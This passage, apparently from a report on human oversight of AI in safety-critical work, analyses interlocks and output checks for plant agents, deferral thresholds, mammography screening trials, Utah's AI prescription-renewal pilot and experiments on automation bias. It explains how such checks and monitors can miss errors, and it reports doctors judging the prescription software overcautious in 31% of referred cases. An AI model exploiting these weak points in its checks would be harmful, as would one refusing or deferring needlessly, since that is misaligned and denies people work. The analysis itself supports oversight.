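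The case is a good example of the design but a weaker precedent for dangerous plants, because overheating in a data centre mainly threatens equipment and service, and temperatures change slowly enough for a five-minute cycle. Both checks may also rely on the same temperature sensor, so if it sticks at 22°C while the room heats up, they may approve the same bad action. A separate thermostat that cuts power at a fixed temperature would protect against that, much as a separate safety system would back up the learned tank controller that Bye discussed.

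A limit can be a range of settings within which a model may make adjustments. Sunberg, Kochenderfer and Pavone (2016), in *Optimized and Trusted Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, started with a trusted avoidance rule for drones that could be too cautious with fixed settings. They let an optimised policy adjust those settings during an encounter, but only within the range in which engineers already trusted the rule. The policy can make the rule less cautious when the situation allows, and the drone still follows a trusted rule if the policy makes a bad adjustment. The approach depends on someone having established that the rule can be trusted throughout that range, including when the settings change during a manoeuvre.

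#### Language-model agents in a plant

An agent built on a language model is harder to confine than a cooling optimiser, because it can issue many kinds of commands in any order. The American and Australian cyber security agencies suggest output checks. In a waterworks, these might accept only listed commands, each within a permitted range.

Checking commands one at a time is not enough. Suppose the agent may raise the flow into a tank by at most 5% per command. Twenty permitted commands multiply the flow by

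1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65.

The check therefore also needs a limit on the total flow. Two commands that are harmless separately can be dangerous together, such as opening a pump's inlet and closing its outlet. A fixed interlock that reads the actual pressure and valve positions can block the combination regardless of the reasons the agent gives. A second language model asked to review the plan could miss the same danger as the first, especially if both rely on the same wrong description of the pipework.

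The strictest design sends plant data to the agent but accepts no commands from it. The agent can then only advise, and an operator checks its suggestions before entering them. This may be slower, but it also forces the plant's management to decide who is responsible for each change.

### Deferral: choosing which cases a person examines

When a task consists of separate cases, a model can decide the ones where its confidence is high and pass the rest to a person. Autonomous mammogram triage works this way, and power-line photographs could be sorted the same way. Suppose a utility has 10,000 photographs of insulators, a model labels each one "cracked" or "sound" with a confidence score, and reviewers correct every error they are shown.

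| The model passes on photographs with confidence below | Photographs for people to review | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 0 | 354 |
| 80% | 500 | 179 |
| 95% | 1,500 | 59 |
| 99% | 3,000 | 14 |
| Everything goes to people | 10,000 | 0 |

The first 500 reviews remove 175 errors, about one for every three photographs. Raising the threshold from 95% to 99% adds 1,500 reviews and removes another 45 errors, one for every 33 photographs. Checking the remaining 7,000 photographs would remove 14 more, one for every 500. In this example, more review always helps, but each step removes fewer errors per photograph, and checking 500 photographs to find one error is very dull work.

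If confidence scores are accurate, the utility should send a photograph to a person when

(1 − confidence) × cost of an error > cost of a review.

If a review costs $5 and an error costs $500, the threshold is 99%. If a cracked insulator could drop a live line on a road, an error might cost $500,000, which raises the threshold to 99.999%. Almost every photograph would then go to a person, and the model would save almost no work. Deferral therefore saves the least work where mistakes are most harmful, unless the model is extremely accurate and its scores are reliable.

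Scores are least reliable on unfamiliar inputs. A typical two-way classifier calculates a score for each label and converts the difference, d, into a confidence of

1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵈ).

A difference of 3 gives 95%, and a difference of 6 gives 99.8%. The formula measures how strongly the image favours one label over the other, not whether the image resembles anything in the training data. Suppose all the training photographs show ceramic insulators and the utility then installs polymer ones. Their smooth surface might push the score far towards "sound", even on a damaged unit, because the training data included no damaged polymer. The photograph would then pass the 99% threshold and no person would see it. The cooling system's rule of discarding low-confidence actions can miss errors for the same reason, as can a driverless car that requests help only when its software detects uncertainty.

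Engineers can add a detector that compares each new image with the training data and sends the unusual ones to a human reviewer. This catches many gross mismatches, such as a photograph of the sky, but it is less reliable when the important difference is small. The detector also has its own threshold, which involves the same trade-off between workload and error.

A simpler safeguard is to send people a random sample of the confident cases as well. By the 3 ÷ r rule, if 1% of those labels are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one error. At the 0.2% error rate in the example's top group, reviewers would need about 1,500 photographs for the same chance. The sample also has to include enough of the new polymer insulators. If they make up only one photograph in 100, a sample of 300 will contain about three.

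## Clinical trials of AI that reads or decides

Breast screening has much the same problem as the utility with its 10,000 photographs. In European programmes, two radiologists usually read each mammogram, and Vara, a Berlin company that sells screening software, estimates that about 97% of the images are normal. Several programmes have therefore tried having software do part of the reading, and a company has begun doing something similar with repeat prescriptions in Utah. Medical researchers can test such arrangements by assigning patients to them at random and tracking their outcomes over the following years, which is possible in few other fields.

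### Cancers found and cancers missed

The easiest result to measure is the detection rate, the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened. A higher rate can be misleading because some small cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm. A tool that finds more of these cancers raises the detection rate, but the women who have them get surgery they do not need.

Interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next planned screening, are a better test. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* puts them at around 30% of cancers in screened women. Some grow quickly after the scan, some do not show up on a mammogram, and radiologists overlook others. Interval cancers tend to be aggressive, and *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*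 notes that they are associated with higher mortality than cancers found at screening. They should become rarer if a tool finds cancers that matter, but their number should stay the same if it finds only harmless ones. However, researchers have to wait about two years for the count, and they need very many women because fewer than two in 1,000 develop an interval cancer.

### MASAI: one reader or two

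The Swedish MASAI trial is the strongest study of AI in screening because it was randomised and counted interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women who entered the trial between April 2021 and December 2022. Half had the standard reading by two radiologists. For the other half, software gave each examination a risk score. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that examinations with a low or intermediate score went to one radiologist and those with a high score to two. The software also marked suspicious areas on the image. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, and the software decided only whether a second one did.

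| Result | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection figures come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports a 44% reduction in reading work. That is about 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, so roughly nine women in ten had a single reader. Some sources give smaller detection figures, 6.1 against 5.1 per 1,000. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, these come from an interim safety check on the first 80,033 women, when the difference just missed statistical significance.

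The researchers designed the trial to show that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse, which they defined in advance as no more than 20% more interval cancers. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the interval is below 1.20, so AI-supported reading met the preset limit. But the interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that interval cancers fell. At the upper end, the AI group would have about 300 more interval cancers per million women.

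The gain in sensitivity looks more impressive, but it follows largely from the detection rate:

6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5%.

Any extra cancer found at screening raises this percentage, including one that would never have caused harm. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by 0.21 per 1,000. On those figures, only about one in seven of the extra cancers would have come to light before the next screening. The others were either caught a round early, which is useful, or would never have caused harm. The European panel thinks they were caught early, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is encouraging but not decisive, since a harmless cancer would often look the same. The next screening round should help settle the question, because fewer cancers should turn up in the AI group if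 the software found them early.

Screening with AI also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48). Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive, and differences of 14 or 10 cases can easily arise by chance. A trial would need many more women and a much longer follow-up to detect a difference in deaths.

For a hospital manager, MASAI's most useful result may be that reading fell by 44% with no sign of more missed cancers. This is good evidence for replacing the second reader on lower-risk scans, but it provides no direct evidence about replacing the first.

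### PRAIM: a tag and an alert

A larger German study, PRAIM, examined a different division of work. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, as German rules require. For each examination, each of them could choose whether to use Vara's viewing software, which had two functions:

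- **Normal tagging.** The software tagged examinations it rated highly unsuspicious as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. This covered 56.7% of all examinations.
- **Safety net.** If a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert appeared and marked the place. The radiologist then reconsidered and either accepted or rejected the suggestion.

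The alert appears only after the radiologist has reached a view, so it cannot influence that first judgment, but the tag is visible from the start and could influence it.

An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used the software. The women did not choose their group, but they were not assigned at random either, so the groups could differ in ways other than AI use. In the AI group, 59.4% of examinations had a "normal" rating, compared with 53.3% in the control group. The researchers corrected for this difference and for which radiologists read the examinations.

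| Per 1,000 women | AI, uncorrected | Control, uncorrected | AI, corrected | Control, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The headline result is a 17.6% increase in cancers found (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Without the correction, the increase is about 8%, and the AI group recalls more women instead of slightly fewer. A correction was clearly necessary, and the result held up when the researchers varied their method. They also tested the correction on a comparison that AI could not have affected. It gave a difference of 0.8%, close to the correct value of zero, but with a margin of around ten percentage points either way. The direction of the result is believable, particularly because MASAI also found an increase, but its size depends on a statistical model in a way that the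 size of MASAI's result does not.

Over half of the extra cancers found in PRAIM were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts, which may or may not become dangerous. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, a difference that chance could explain. Eisemann and colleagues report detection and recalls but no interval cancers, so their results don't show how many of the extra cancers would have caused harm.

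In the AI group of 260,739 women, the alert appeared 2,233 times and radiologists accepted it 1,077 times. They recalled 541 of the women whose alerts they accepted, and 204 of those recalled had cancer, about 12% of all the cancers found in the group. The second reader might have found some of these cancers without the alert. Radiologists rejected more than half of the alerts, and a later count of interval cancers among those women would show how often the rejections were correct.

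### Results that no clinician reads

Some systems issue a result on their own. According to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, the first in any field of medicine was IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, which the FDA authorised in April 2018. A family doctor's staff photograph the patient's retinas, and the software checks the images for damage caused by diabetes. It then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in a year.

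The trial behind that decision enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites. It compared the software's results with an independent reading centre's grades of more detailed images of the same eyes. The software detected about 87% of the patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the others. Missing roughly one case in eight was acceptable partly because the disease usually progresses slowly and many patients would otherwise have had no eye examination at all. The trial tested the software working by itself in the setting where doctors would use it, which is closer to the eventual use than most approval studies. It measured accuracy and did not follow patients to see whether fewer of them lost their sight.

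In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays that it rates as free of abnormalities and leaves the rest to radiologists. Danish researchers later ran it on 1,529 stored X-rays from hospital patients. It flagged 99% of the abnormal X-rays but cleared only 28% of the normal ones, about 8% of the total. Around 1,100 of the X-rays were abnormal, so the 1% it missed made up about 10 of the roughly 130 it cleared, or one in 13, though these abnormalities were not necessarily dangerous. When most patients are ill, even a low miss rate can leave a substantial share of abnormal X-rays among those cleared. Screening suits this kind of autonomy much better because nearly everyone screened is healthy.

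Vara received CE certification on 2 September 2026. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*, the software may report clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist reading them, while at least one radiologist reads each of the others. Whether a programme may use it this way still depends on national guidelines, and Vara does not expect programmes to switch immediately.

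### From assisted reading to unread scans

The Next Web points out that PRAIM, the main published study behind Vara's product, tested assisted reading by two radiologists, not the newly certified use. Some of its data still bear on that use, because radiologists read the tagged scans and their findings show what a programme would have missed by skipping those scans.

Radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 examinations the AI rated normal, or one in 5,800. The rate was one in 7,700 in the AI group and one in 4,300 (25 in 107,164) in the control group, which is probably the fairer figure because those readers worked without the tags. The difference may be due to chance, or radiologists may have looked less carefully at scans tagged "normal", on which they typically spent 16 seconds instead of 30. However, they sent about the same share of these scans to a consensus meeting as the control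 readers did, which is evidence against less careful reading. At the control group's rate, leaving tagged scans unread would miss about 120 cancers per million women screened that radiologists would otherwise have found.

Leaving out the second look at examinations the AI tagged "normal" would also spare many women a needless recall and save reading time. To find those 45 cancers, radiologists recalled 3,067 women, or 68 for each cancer, compared with about 7 for each across the whole study. Most of these recalls therefore frightened women who turned out to be well. In the AI group, tagged examinations took 39 seconds to read on average and the others 67, so removing the 59% that were tagged would save about 46% of the reading time.

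Eisemann and colleagues simulated leaving the tagged scans unread by treating them all as normal and discarding whatever radiologists had found in them. Detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls were 15% lower. This is the best evidence for Vara's case, but the 16.7% is the gain from the safety-net alert minus the loss from not reading the tagged scans. A programme could avoid that loss by using the alert while radiologists still read every scan. The reason to leave scans unread is to reduce work and recalls, and a health service has to decide whether that is worth the missed cancers.

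The simulation is inconclusive for three reasons. It counts only cancers that radiologists found, so it omits those that both they and the software missed, which would appear later as interval cancers. It assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans as they did before. And it keeps two readers for those scans, whereas the certification requires only one. MASAI supports a single reader for lower-risk examinations, but it kept two for high-risk ones. No trial has yet tested a programme that leaves the clearest scans unread and has one person read each of the rest. Researchers could test this by randomising women between read and unread reporting, with interval cancers as the main outcome. The certification makes such a trial easier to arrange.

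### Watching a site for drift

Drift can begin when a clinic buys a new machine or starts inviting a different age group, and even moving from stored scans to live ones can affect a model's performance. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes Google's mammography system, which did well on 115,973 stored British mammograms. When researchers connected it to 12 working sites, without letting it affect care, the new images differed enough from the stored ones that the researchers had to reset the system's threshold.

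Vara addresses this with a monitoring system called ATMON. According to the company, ATMON sets and tracks the threshold at each site, watches for changes in mammography equipment, and follows daily performance signals and rates of cancer detection and recall. If these move outside set limits, radiologists at the site go back to reading everything. Vara presents this as the human oversight that the EU's AI Act will require of such products. The oversight applies to the system as a whole, because errors in individual reports can't be corrected if no one reads them.

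Monitoring of this kind should catch a sudden fault. If a new machine makes the share of "normal" scans jump from 57% to 75%, staff can see it within days. A rough calculation shows that a slow loss of accuracy on cancers is far harder to notice. The typical PRAIM site screened about 2,000 women a month and found about 12 cancers, give or take three or four by chance. If the software began to clear one cancer in ten by mistake, the site would find about one fewer a month, and it would take around four years to tell that apart from chance. Vara says its software handles more than 250,000 screenings a month in Germany. In combined data on that scale, the same loss would show up within a month or so if it affected every site, but a fault in one clinic's machine would be hidden by the average.

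Checking a random sample of the unread scans is of limited use. At the control group's rate of one cancer in 4,300 scans, the 3 ÷ r rule gives a sample of about 13,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one cancer, which is more scans than the site would clear in eleven months. Interval cancers would provide the firmest evidence, but it could take up to two years to become available. A programme that adopts autonomous reporting therefore needs a link to its cancer registry as much as it needs a dashboard.

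### Utah's prescription pilot

In a Utah pilot that began in January 2026, an AI system from the company Doctronic decides whether to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs when residents ask. Utah waived its rules to allow this, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The pilot has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether patients do better or worse than with a doctor.

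A renewal works like this:

1. The patient proves his or her identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software compares the details with Surescripts, a national record of prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor.
3. It asks about the condition, side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
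4. It applies clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.
5. The pharmacist sees that an AI system produced the renewal and can refer it to a doctor. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) bars the software from starting a new drug, changing a treatment or renewing a controlled substance. The agreement sets out three phases. All parties signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft.

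| Phase | Patients | When a doctor reviews the renewal | Form of supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every time, before it goes to the pharmacy | Approval before action |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every time, after it has gone | Review afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | Afterwards, for 5–10% of renewals each month | Review afterwards, by sample |

Press accounts differ on these terms. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes doctors reviewing the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, which would mean many more reviews. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the second phase as a 10% sample, which would mean far fewer. The signed agreement supports neither version. The widely quoted figure of 99% agreement with doctors, which Deseret News (2026) reported at the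 launch, comes from the company's own earlier study of 500 urgent-care consultations, not renewals. In that study, treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases, but the leading diagnosis matched in only 81%.

#### What the agreement rates mean

In May the state published results for the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor then reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two doctors considered renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the software recommended it.

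If the rates stayed the same in the second phase, the software would renew 720 prescriptions per 1,000 requests. The first doctor would want more information on about 65 of them, and neither doctor would be satisfied with about 22. Such a prescription waits in the first phase, but in the second the patient may already be taking the pills. A prompt review would still prevent most of the harm from a drug that slowly damages the kidneys, but might come too late to prevent a dangerous interaction with another drug.

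Doctors also judged the software overly cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. The software would then handle up to another 9% of all requests without a doctor, probably including some that doctors were right to want to review. State officials said they welcomed the caution and were in no hurry to reduce it.

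*Healthcare AI*, a set of State of Utah slides for the medical board, reports that doctors agree with the software as often as they agree with each other. This is a sensible benchmark because doctors often differ, but they were all judging information that the software had gathered. If a patient forgets to mention a new kidney disease, the software and both doctors may agree on the same wrong answer. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has since started an independent evaluation.

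The missing information worries the state as well. In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) acknowledged that Surescripts shows which drugs a patient collected, but not blood tests, blood pressure or a doctor's notes. It recommended that Doctronic encourage but not require patients to share their full records, mainly because ordinary care is often no better. A covering doctor may approve a queue of renewals with little review, it noted, and a Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill without asking a doctor. The comparison is fair up to a point, but the office also acknowledged that the missing history matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

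The memo is inconsistent about the drug list. It says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but it proposes requiring recent laboratory results before renewals of the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. It also proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. The later slides report that one drug has been removed from the list.

#### The medical board's objection

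On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They complained that they had learned of the pilot only after it had started. They also argued that each prescription renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment, because a patient who keeps refilling without one can stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

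The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that a licensed doctor was approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. This was an answer to the board's concerns about the pilot as it ran in April, but not about the later phases, when renewals would no longer need a doctor's prior approval. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, warned in May that human review would then become episodic instead of continuous. However, many renewals in ordinary practice do not get the careful reassessment the board describes, which weakens its argument. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) raises a more practical concern. Doctors use an expiring prescription to bring patients in, and may then notice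 something unrelated to the drug.

The pilot is too small to reveal rare harms. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents, and also no robust evidence yet of benefit. By the 3 ÷ r rule, 250 patients without a serious incident show only that the rate is probably below 1.2%. After all 1,250 patients in the first two phases, the limit would be about one in 400. Suppose the true rate is one patient in 5,000. The chance of seeing no case among 1,250 patients is then

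e^(−1,250 ÷ 5,000) ≈ 78%,

and the pilot would most likely reach its third phase with a clean record. A service with 100,000 patients would then harm about 20 of them. This assumes that somebody would connect the harm with the renewal, which is far from certain when a patient with heart disease has a stroke.

The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, when Fierce Healthcare interviewed the company. In October, *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) still described lighter oversight as something the state planned. The original agreement ran for 12 months from late October 2025 and allowed one extension of up to a year. Utah does not appear to have announced an extension or a move to the second phase. The state is considering about 40 other proposals for healthcare pilots. Yesil mentions one participant that is moving into first prescriptions for acne,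 which goes beyond renewing what a doctor has already chosen.

### Routine cases first

These systems perform very different tasks, but all rely on deferral, and their developers all chose to start with normal or routine cases.

| System | What it settles alone | Where other cases go | What may catch a wrong clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | Retinas without more than mild disease | An eye specialist | The next yearly test |
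| ChestLink | X-rays without abnormalities | A radiologist | The doctor treating the patient |
| Vara | Clearly normal screening mammograms | At least one radiologist | Symptoms, or the next screening round |
| Doctronic, from phase two | Routine renewals | A doctor | The pharmacist, a later review or the next visit |

Routine cases are a sensible place to start because they are the most numerous, and so offer the largest saving, and because there is plenty of data on them. But a wrong clearance is hard to discover, since no specialist examines the case and the patient has been told that all is well. The last column of the table is therefore important. A yearly eye test gives a dependable second chance to catch a slow disease, while a woman with a fast-growing cancer may not be diagnosed until she finds a lump.

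The arrangement also changes which scans radiologists read. In PRAIM, screening found cancer in 6 of every 1,000 women. If the scans tagged normal had been removed, the rate would have been 14 in 1,000, and radiologists would have read only the harder images. They might read better with fewer dull cases, or they might tire faster and lose their sense of what an ordinary scan looks like. Neither PRAIM nor MASAI measured how well radiologists read when the scans tagged normal are removed.

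## Experiments on people who supervise machines

Trials such as MASAI measure how well readers and software perform together, but they rarely show whether the readers catch the software's mistakes. Experimenters test this by deliberately showing people incorrect outputs and counting how many they correct.

### When a supervisor adds errors

Take a model that answers yes or no and a supervisor who can reverse any answer. The model errs at rate e. The supervisor reverses a share c of the wrong answers, but also a share f of the right ones. The error rate after supervision is

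e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f.

Suppose a model is wrong 1% of the time, and its supervisor catches 90% of its errors but also reverses 2% of its correct answers. In 10,000 cases, the model alone makes 100 errors. The supervisor corrects 90 of them but introduces 198 new ones, so the final error rate is about 2.1%, about twice the model's rate alone.

Supervision reduces errors only if ec is greater than (1 − e)f. In this example, the supervisor must reverse fewer than one correct answer in 110. If a better model errs only once in 1,000 cases, the limit falls to about one in 1,110. A supervisor therefore has to become more accurate as the model improves, while seeing fewer errors to learn from.

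The formula weights all errors equally, but they are rarely equally harmful in systems where failure can be fatal. Adding 198 errors to remove 90 is still worthwhile if each error removed would have done more than 2.2 times as much harm as each one added. Reversing a correct "all clear" may lead to an unnecessary test, while reversing a correct alarm may lead to a patient's death. A safety manager should therefore do the calculation separately for each type of reversal.

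### Errors that people let through

Thomas Dratsch of University Hospital Cologne and his colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for categorising breast findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The accuracy figures below come from *Augmentation or erosion?*, and the last column gives the formula's result for the last 40 mammograms.

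| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |
| Suggestions alone | – | – | 30% |

The suggestions were wrong 30% of the time, yet only the very experienced radiologists did better than the suggestions alone, and only slightly. The drop from 80% to 20% overstates the harm because correct suggestions helped radiologists reach the 80%. A wrong category is also not always a missed cancer. On the other hand, a real product would err much less often, which would give radiologists less reason to stay suspicious.

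Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and her colleagues have since run a pilot study of a commercial AI product, using cameras to track readers' eyes. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the results, published in July 2026. Ten readers read 60 mammograms unaided and again with the software six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. Their rate of eye fixations changed little, from 0.47 to 0.44 per second, so the software probably affected what they concluded more than how hard they looked.

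False alarms did much less damage. On the 14 healthy mammograms that the software wrongly marked, readers gave the all-clear more often with the software (39%) than without it (21%). Chen's team concluded that makers should concentrate on avoiding missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false marks. Extra marks still slowed readers, who took 34 seconds instead of 25 on images with four or more.

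These results are consistent with the screening trials, in which radiologists using AI found more cancers. Chen's team chose the cases so that the software would miss 14 of the 40 cancers. A tool that misses few cancers can raise detection overall even if it makes readers worse at finding the ones it misses.

Less experienced scan readers may be more vulnerable to false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries. When the software marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the software. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it.

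In a larger experiment, described in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten patients and rated their concern from 0 to 10. *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State University, 2025) reports that accurate predictions of an emergency improved performance by 50–60%, while the most misleading ones worsened it by more than 100%. A fall that large presumably means participants worried more about stable patients than about those in danger. A hospital that tried the software only on typical cases would see the improvement but not the decline, so the researchers want buyers to test staff and software together on good, mediocre and bad predictions.

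Supervisors miss some of a model's errors because the cases are hard for people too, not only because of automation bias. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) tested 69 physicians and found that they did worse on the cases the AI got wrong even when they saw no AI prediction. A supervisor's accuracy on ordinary cases is therefore a poor estimate of c, which depends on the cases that the model gets wrong.

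### Good advice that people waste

People can also give a model too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays, with and without AI predictions and with and without the patient's clinical history. They measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average.

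The radiologists' estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's predictions, so they had not ignored it. They did better when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and worse when it was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the radiologists giving the AI's prediction too little weight and treating it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

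Suppose a radiologist starts from even odds, sees a shadow and raises the odds of disease to 3 to 1, or 75%. The AI also gives 3 to 1, based on the same shadow. If its prediction adds no new information, the probability should stay at 75%. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent evidence multiplies the odds by 3 again, to 9 to 1, or 90%. One who treats it as independent but gives it half the weight multiplies by √3 instead and reaches 84%, which is still too high.

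*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed the data across all 15 findings for which the AI gave predictions. Average accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it, or one fewer error in about 190 judgments. Less accurate radiologists gained more from the AI. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their performance also gained more, though a typical difference in this trait added only about half a percentage point. A hospital could measure the trait with old cases before choosing who supervises the AI, but nobody has shown that doing so would improve care.

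Supervisors also have their own preferences. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, ran an experiment for the European Commission's research centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants. Some received no AI advice, some received advice from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality, and others from a "fair" model that did not. The professionals knew which model was advising them but followed the two models equally often.

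Participants did not follow either model's advice very closely. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always complying. The advice still influenced them. They favoured women without AI and men with the generic model, while the gender difference disappeared with the fair model. Hiring is not safety-critical, but the experiment tests the kind of oversight that Article 14 of the AI Act requires, and the overseers rejected much useful advice while the model's bias still affected their choices. In later interviews, participants prioritised their company's interests over their own view of fairness, which is relevant to the "fitting intentions" that Sterz and colleagues require of a supervisor.

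### A hundred experiments together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

| People with AI, compared with | Effect (g) |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 |
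| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where AI was better | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but the combination usually did worse than the better of the two alone. In one set of experiments, people classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the machine.

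This is awkward for anyone who relies on people to oversee a very capable model. The experiments were published between January 2020 and mid-2023, and models have improved a great deal since, so more tasks now belong in the last row. But where law or ethics forbids leaving a decision to the machine, the first row is the relevant comparison, and it favours giving people the AI.

### Attention and skill over time

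Most such experiments last a single session, while real supervisors work for months and may rarely see a failure. Rarity itself makes failures harder to notice. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in simulated baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when only one in a hundred did. The Cologne radiologists received wrong suggestions in 30% of their test cases, so supervisors of a system that errs once in a thousand cases might catch a smaller share of its errors than the radiologists did.

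*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which 76 drivers supervised a highly reliable self-steering car on a test track. Within half an hour, the car headed for a stationary car or a garbage bag in its lane. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of them still crashed. They saw the obstacle and apparently expected the car to avoid it. A system that only checks where a driver is looking might prevent distraction like that of the safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash, but it would not have helped these drivers.

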